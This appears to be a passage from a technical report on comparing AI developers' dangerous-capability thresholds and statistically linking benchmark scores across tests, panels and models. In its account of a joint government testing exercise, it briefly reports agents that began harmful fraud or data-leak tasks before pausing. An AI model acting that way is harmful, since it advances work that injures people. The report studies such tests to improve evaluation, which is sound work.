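Developers already judge their models against written standards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before the company deploys a model that reaches the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends which safeguards to use. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones.

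OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry looks much like CB-1 but may be easier to reach. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help that enables them to create known threats. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, defines CB-1 as significant help for people with similar training to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them, with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model that helped someone with basic training make a small amount of a known poison might therefore reach High but not CB-1.

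The companies may also require different degrees of certainty. *CB Threat Models* gives the CB-1 verdict on Claude Mythos Preview as "likely crossed". In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Two panels could agree completely about what a model can do and still put it at different levels, if one acts when a capability is possible and the other waits until it is probable.

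Standards can also shift over time. In Murray and colleagues' study, one expert argued that existing models could probably already solve the easiest challenge, so any substantial help to criminals should already have been visible. Judges who compare each model with its contemporaries in this way will expect more of every new generation before they call it dangerous. OpenAI's definition offers some protection because it measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so the added help doesn't shrink as other tools improve. But judges will find it harder each year to imagine what a novice could have done with those older tools.

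The wording of thresholds also changes. Anthropic (2026) clarified its threshold for AI research in April after readers found the language unclear. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that CB-2 used to refer to helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources, and now requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. The new wording seems stricter, although Anthropic calls it a clarification, because a model could help such a team a great deal without being able to replace a leading specialist. Judges would have to reassess any model rated under the old wording before using it as an example of the new level.

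A shared moderation exercise could show how the two companies' levels correspond. Each company would submit a file on each of its models, with the model's name removed, containing test results, transcripts and reports from any trials with human participants. Judges from both companies and from outside would rank the files by hazard, look for points where the hazard seems to change in kind, and compare the models on either side with both sets of definitions. They could then list which models at High also reach CB-1. The companies could keep their different tests, but they would have to share transcripts of dangerous work, since those are the most useful examples, and that would be difficult. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Canadian AI safety institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold sensitive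 details of weapons and cyber tests.

### How precisely two panels' agreement can be known

Before relying on such a table, a regulator would want to know how often two panels put the same model at the same level. Suppose two panels separately judge twelve models and agree on ten, or 83 percent. The Wilson interval, the usual interval for a proportion from a small sample, runs from 55 to 95 percent. The next table gives the interval at the same rate of agreement for other numbers of models.

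| Systems judged | Systems on which the panels agree | 95% interval for the rate of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 44–97% |
| 12 | 10 | 55–95% |
| 30 | 25 | 66–93% |
| 120 | 100 | 76–89% |

Related systems widen the interval here, as they do for other links, because two panels that disagree about one system will probably disagree about its close relatives for the same reason. If the twelve systems come from four families of three, and the correlation within families is 0.5, they provide only as much information as six unrelated systems, and the interval runs from 44 to 97 percent.

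High agreement can also hide disagreement about the dangerous systems. Suppose each panel puts three of the twelve systems above the threshold, and two of the three are the same. The panels then agree on ten systems, but both consider eight of these safe. Of the four systems that at least one panel considers dangerous, they agree on only two. Panels that each picked three systems at random would agree on ten or more about 13 percent of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the two panels apply the same standard.

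More judges would make each panel's ratings more reliable. If individual judges' ratings of the same model have a standard deviation of 10 points on a hazard scale, the average of five independent judges has a standard error of 4.5 points, and the average of twenty has a standard error of 2.2. Larger panels would therefore disagree less often by chance about borderline models. They could still read the evidence differently, as Murray and colleagues' two groups did, though adding more separate panels would show how common each reading is. Larger panels also would not narrow the interval in the table for a given rate of agreement, because that uncertainty comes from the number of systems. Agreement on ten of twelve systems would give an interval from 55 to 95 percent even with a thousand judges on each panel.

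### Joint tests by governments

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes, has run joint tests that resemble parts of a moderation exercise. Its pilot compared members' methods on a single model. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the network's third exercise, which tested two AI agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Human annotators and two AI judges then decided whether each agent had behaved safely.

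The first AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the second on 23 to 41 percent. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts the averages at about 23 and 28 percent. Some disagreements came from borderline behaviour. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the human annotators failed it for partly complying, while some AI judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished the task. The human annotators sometimes disagreed with one another too. One could see harm where another saw none, and some gave a pass or fail where others preferred to record that neither applied. The institutes discussed definitions throughout the exercise, and Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on ambiguous tasks before testing begins.

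The exercise compared verdicts on single tasks, and the institutes did not try to match developers' hazard levels. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also does not list common hazard levels among its areas of agreement. Members were still discussing whether evaluations should start from a model of how harm would occur. The network's later guidance covers test settings and scoring criteria. Following it would give judges more comparable evidence, but they would still have to decide what level of hazard the evidence shows.

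The exercise covered only two agents, which would limit it even if the verdicts had been about hazard levels. With 156 tasks, a disagreement rate of 23 percent in one language has a 95 percent interval of about 7 points either way, which is precise enough to compare judges. But if two panels had used the verdicts to assign each agent a hazard level and had agreed on both, the 95 percent interval for their rate of agreement on other agents would run from 34 to 100 percent.

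## Ways to strengthen a link without more frontier models

Testers can strengthen a link by choosing more carefully which models take both tests, adding weaker models, testing one model in several versions, sharing questions between the tests, or rating the difficulty of the tasks directly. Each option reduces part of the error in a linked score, but some introduce new errors.

### Choosing the common models

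A tester with the money to run ten models on both tests shouldn't settle for the ten that are easiest to get. The formula for the standard error of a linear link shows what to look for. In the running example, σ_Y²(1 − ρ) equals 22.5, the variance of the part of a score that is specific to one test. That figure stays the same for a more varied set of models, because σ_Y and ρ rise together. If d is the distance in points between a score on X and the average of the common models, and σ is their standard deviation, the formula becomes

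SE² = 22.5 × [2 + (1 + ρ)d² ÷ σ²] ÷ N

Doubling N halves the whole squared error. Doubling the spread σ cuts the second term, which is the larger one for a frontier model, to about a quarter. The table compares several panels.

| Common models | SE at 50 on X | SE at 80 on X | SE at 95 on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty drawn at random | 1.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Ten drawn at random | 2.1 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Ten strong models (average 70, standard deviation 8) | 5.3 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
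| Ten evenly spaced from 20 to 80 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Five near 20 and five near 80 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

Five weak and five strong models do almost as well as thirty random ones. But without models in between, the tester couldn't tell whether the link is straight or curved. This matters at 95 on X, where the linear link and the circle arc differ by 8 points. Spacing the models evenly loses some precision but lets the tester check the link's shape. The ten strong models give a fairly good link at 80, which is not far above their average, but a poor one for comparisons with older models.

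Costa likewise recommends choosing common systems across the old score range and across model families, and notes that a wider spread of scores can greatly reduce the number needed. Detecting a 10 percent departure from a slope of 1 between METR's two versions would take about 31 systems with the present spread, or about 15 with one and a half times that spread. The choice of developers matters just as much. If the correlation r within families is 0.5, ten models from two developers are equivalent to only 3.3 models from unrelated developers.

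A panel of models is most useful if testers can rerun it on every new edition of a test. METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn others. Costa's list of designs includes a "sentinel panel" of open-weight models that testers rerun repeatedly. Testers who have stored the weights can keep running these models even if the developers withdraw them. Including closed models would require their developers to keep frozen copies running after taking the models off the market.

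The main objection to a fixed reference panel is that it falls behind the frontier. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, used a panel of nine language models for tests of behaviours such as refusing harmful requests. Each model attempted each question 40 times. Wang and colleagues used the results to estimate how difficult each question was, then held those estimates fixed to place new models on the same scale. The method assumes that the panel's range of ability covers the new models, and they acknowledge that future models may fall outside it. They also keep a question only if at least one of the nine passes it between 20 and 80 percent of the time. This removes the questions that all nine nearly always fail, which could be the most informative ones for a stronger model.

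Their remedy is to write new questions for such a model and estimate the questions' difficulty from the same nine models. This works less well the further the model is ahead of the panel. If it is 3 logits above the strongest panel member, that member passes 5 percent of the time, or about twice in 40 attempts, on a question the new model has an even chance of passing. More attempts would make the 5 percent more exact, but the difficulty estimate would still rely mostly on one model, whose particular strengths could easily shift it by half a logit. A tester can avoid this by renewing the panel gradually. If two of ten models change each year, successive panels share eight members and the strongest members stay close to the frontier.

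### Adding open-weight models

Open-weight models are plentiful, and running them takes only computing time. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks to as many as 192 models, including open-weight models of 1 billion to about a trillion parameters. Krumdick and colleagues collected answers from 65 models to each of 109,564 questions, about 7 million answers in all.

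These counts overstate the number of independent examinees. Of the 192 models, 36 come from Alibaba, and if r is 0.5, those 36 would count as about two independent examinees. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found two entries in a model-hosting service's catalogue that seemed to be the same model under different names.

Weak models can make a link more precise at the frontier, but it takes many of them. Suppose a tester adds 100 unrelated open-weight models to the thirty in the running example, and they average 35 on X with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error at 80 falls from 2.7 points to 1.9. Adding 29 more models like the original thirty would have the same effect, so each weak model helps about 0.3 times as much as one of those.

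This assumes that the weak models lie on the same straight line. If the true relation is the logistic curve, which converts 80 on X to 73 on Y, the line fitted to the original thirty models gives 70. The 100 weak models sit where the curve is flatter, so adding them lowers the line's slope and its prediction at 80 falls to about 68. The typical error at 80, counting both bias and random error, rises from about 4 points to about 5, even though the standard error has fallen.

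Weak models also provide little information about hard tasks. Testing a hundred models that each have a 3 percent chance of solving a task gives about as precise an estimate of its difficulty as testing twelve models that each have a 50 percent chance.

The tester can still use open-weight models to learn whether the relation is curved and how steeply each item separates strong models from weak ones, then use the frontier models to set the height of the curve. The tester can check for a shift in the frontier models by fitting the curve without them and measuring how far their Y scores fall from it. With eight frontier models, this check would usually detect a shift of 7 or 8 points but often miss one of 3 points.

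Existing data sets can't establish how well item estimates from weak models apply to the strongest ones. Krumdick and colleagues have only a preliminary analysis suggesting that their results apply to reasoning models. If open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, as CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a tester may be able to check this year's frontier link next year, using open-weight models of the same strength. That check would come too late for a decision about releasing a model today.

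### Making several examinees from one model

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Scores rise from low to high as training proceeds, so one model's checkpoints can serve as examinees across the whole range. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,612 checkpoints on 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. Testers can also get more examinees from a finished model by running it with different reasoning budgets or tools.

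Checkpoints of one model share its architecture and much of its training data, so they will tend to deviate from a link in the same direction. If the correlation between their deviations, r, is 0.9, 30 checkpoints (ten from each of three models) count as only 3.3 independent examinees. At the average score, a link based on them would have a standard error of 3.7 points, three times that of a link based on 30 unrelated models.

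Checkpoints of the same model can be much more useful for estimating the line's slope than its height, because a deviation they all share raises or lowers the whole line without tilting it. With r at 0.9, the remaining scatter in the running example is 2.1 points, and ten checkpoints spread evenly from 20 to 80 on X give the slope a standard error of about 0.035, compared with 0.08 from thirty independent models. A tester could take the slope from the checkpoints and the height from seven unrelated models. The standard error at 80 would then be 2.7 points, the same as with thirty independent models, compared with 5.6 for the seven models alone.

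That result assumes that scores on X and Y rise together during training in the same proportion as they do from one model to another, and this assumption may well be false. If each model has its own slope, and the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the error at 80 is 4.1 points. Checkpoints from several developers would show how much the slopes differ, but outsiders can rarely get them. Costa contrasts Pythia, a set of open models with many published checkpoints, with frontier releases, whose public records don't allow this kind of study.

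Varying the reasoning budget is riskier still. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, compared 15 language models and found that knowledge scores depended mostly on model size, while models that reason at length before answering did better at quantitative and logical reasoning. So if X is a knowledge exam and Y requires long reasoning, a larger budget might add 2 points on X and 12 on Y. An analyst who treated the settings as separate examinees would get a slope of 6. That slope describes the effect of extra reasoning and would be useless for comparing two models with the same budget. Changing the tools can cause the same problem when only one test allows them.

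Truong and colleagues report reliable estimates of question difficulty from as few as two examinees when the data record probabilities of success instead of single right or wrong answers. That is 30 to 60 times fewer examinees than with right-or-wrong data. However, this result comes from a simulation. They drew abilities and difficulties from bell curves, calculated the probabilities of success from an IRT model, and added a random error of only about one percentage point. The simulated examinees therefore had no individual strengths or weaknesses beyond those in the model.

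Using probabilities instead of single answers removes the luck in those answers, which helps whenever luck is the main source of error. With so little noise left, two examinees of known ability are enough to estimate the difficulty of a medium question to within about 0.03 logits. But if real models have individual strengths with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the error with two of them is about 0.35 logits, twelve times as large. Probabilities can't show how a model from another developer would differ.

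### Common questions in place of common models

If two tests share some questions, no model has to take both tests in full. Fixed-parameter calibration uses this to extend a test over time. The analyst fits an IRT model to the original test, chooses some of its questions as anchors, and freezes their estimated difficulties and slopes. When a new test arrives, a group of models answers the anchors and the new questions. The analyst uses the frozen values and the anchor answers to estimate those models' abilities, then uses those abilities to estimate the difficulty of the new questions. Older models keep their positions on the scale without being rerun.

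*Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 395 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard, and on 428 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, adding the benchmarks or subjects one at a time. With 100 anchor questions from each, the method predicted models' full scores with an average error of 2 to 3 percentage points, and the error stayed about the same as the collection grew. Refitting everything at each step took more computation and was no more accurate.

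The results are less striking when compared with simple random sampling. A random sample of 100 questions predicts a full score with an average error of at most 4 points, without any IRT model. On the leaderboard data, the method's predicted rankings had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones, compared with 0.91 for random samples. More importantly, each new model had answered 100 questions from the benchmark whose score Habba and colleagues predicted. The trial therefore doesn't show that anchors from one benchmark can predict scores on another for a model that has answered none of the second benchmark's questions. Two developers who wanted this accuracy would each have to test their models on some of the other's questions.

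The method also still needs many models, because testers must first estimate the frozen values from a set of reference models. On the leaderboard data, the errors were unstable with 25 reference models, and the method became reliable at roughly 100. On MMLU, 25 were enough, perhaps because its subjects resemble one another more than the leaderboard's six benchmarks do. The reference models can be old ones that testers never run again, so it is easier to find 100 of them. But estimates from old, weak models may not hold for frontier models.

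For hazard tests, the biggest drawback of sharing questions is the loss of secrecy. Developers keep these questions private because models could train on the answers and because some questions could help an attacker. Every shared question increases both risks. A leak would also distort the scale. Suppose practice on leaked anchors makes new models half a logit better at them, so that a model with an even chance of answering an anchor correctly now has a 62 percent chance. The fit then overestimates both the ability of these models and the difficulty of the new, unshared questions by half a logit. Because the analyst freezes those values too, the error stays in the scale at every later step.

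Using fewer questions reduces the exposure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions, each chosen according to the model's earlier answers, estimated scores on three of their eight benchmarks with 18 to 34 percent less error than ten random ones. With 50 questions, the advantage disappeared on five of the eight. They caution that questions that are informative today may not be informative for future models. Habba and colleagues got clearly worse predictions when they picked only the questions with the steepest slopes than when they picked a varied set.

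A government institute could also hold the shared questions and run them on both developers' models, so that neither developer sees the other's models. Both would have to trust the institute with access to unreleased models. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a rigorous science of AI evaluation requires results for each item. Developers might fear that publishing these would reveal hazardous material, but they could publish the results of a hazard test without the questions. An IRT fit needs only a table of which items each model got right, and the items can be identified by code numbers.

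### Scales that don't depend on which models took the tests

In an IRT fit, a task is hard if the models in the data failed it, so a different set of models would give different difficulties. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by rating what each task demands. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of several fields and understanding other minds. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5 and above, with worked examples. They then used an AI model to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

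Ratings like these can link two tests using results from only one model. Suppose X has equal numbers of tasks at levels 2, 3 and 4 of one demand, and Y has equal numbers at levels 3, 4 and 5. A model solves 98 percent of X's tasks at level 2, 88 percent at level 3 and 50 percent at level 4, for a score of 79. If its success keeps falling along the same curve, it will solve 12 percent at level 5 and score 50 on Y.

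However, the ratings introduce their own errors. If the raters placed all of Y's tasks half a level too low, the model would actually score 35, not 50. Every linked score would contain this kind of error, and adding tasks or models would not reduce it. Random disagreements between raters average out over many tasks, but a consistent bias does not. Using one AI model for all the ratings makes such a bias more likely. Zhou and colleagues checked the AI ratings against human ones, but human raters could still share a mistaken view of what makes a task hard for an AI model.

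The scale isn't wholly independent of AI models either. Checking whether tasks at higher levels are harder for AI requires testing models on them, and the 15 models in the study come from three families. With five models per family and r at 0.5, they count as only five independent ones. The 18 demands also leave out much that matters for hazards, such as practical laboratory skill. Zhou and colleagues say that others can add scales, including ones for safety, but each would need its own rubric and validation.

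The time a human expert needs to finish a task is another measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any AI model. METR uses it for its time horizons, but the change from version 1.0 to 1.1 shows its limits. Weaker models got shorter horizons on version 1.1 and stronger models got longer ones, even though both versions express results in human time. Two tasks that take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so a new mix of tasks can change the horizons even if the human times are exact.

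The times are not exact, but if one expert is timed on each task and experts typically differ by a factor of two, the average over 100 tasks is still accurate to within about 7 percent. But if the experts timed on Y consistently took 1.5 times as long as those timed on X would have, every horizon on Y would be 1.5 times too long. Costa therefore asks for human baselines that state who the participants were and what expertise they had, match their tools and time limits to the models', and keep repeated measurements. Some hazards can have no direct baseline because nobody can time an expert making a real weapon, so testers have to time safe substitutes, which may be easier or harder.

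Ratings and human times are more useful as a supplement to common models than as a replacement. Suppose raters judge Y to be 14 points harder than X, with a standard error of 5 points that allows for bias, and results from seven common models put the difference at 10 points, with a standard error of 2.5. Weighting the two estimates by precision, as the empirical Bayes method does with earlier links, gives 10.8 points with a standard error of 2.2. The gain in precision is small, but a large disagreement between the estimates would be a sign that one of them is wrong.

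### What a linked result should report

To judge a linked score, a reader needs to know how the analyst obtained it. The table shows what a report on the running example could contain for a new model that scores 80 on X. The developers, dates and omitted results are invented, like the rest of the example.

| What to report | Running example |
|---|---|
| Common models and their families | Thirty named models, five from each of six developers; they count as about ten if r is 0.5 |
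| Range of scores covered | 20 to 80 on X |
| Prediction and 95% interval for a new model | 67 on Y; 53 to 81 if the thirty are independent, about 49 to 85 if they count as ten |
| Linked score with each developer left out | 67 to 72, compared with 70 for all six |
| Date of the fit | September 2026, with models released up to August |

The interval has to be the one for a new model, which extends 14 points either way here. An interval based on the standard error of linking alone would extend only about 5.

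Analysts often test a link by leaving out one model at a time, as Costa did for METR's two versions. When models come in families, this makes the link look too stable, because other models from the same family remain in the data. Leaving out all of a developer's models at once is a fairer test. With six developers and a standard error of 4.6 points, removing one developer typically moves the linked score by about 2 points through chance alone. A move of 6 points would suggest that the link depends heavily on that developer's models, and the report should then name the developer.

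If a link comes from an IRT fit, the report should also name the estimation method, because Jiang and colleagues found that some methods become unreliable with few models. The report should also give the version of each test and the exact scaffold, tools, judge and computing budget, which Costa lists for forecasts. Without these, another tester can't add a new model to the link under the same conditions.

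The date and the range show when a link is being used beyond the data behind it. If a developer outside the six releases a model in 2027 that scores 88 on X, the reader can see that the link has no data on that developer, on models that recent or on scores that high. Running the model on Y would then be better than any correction to the link.
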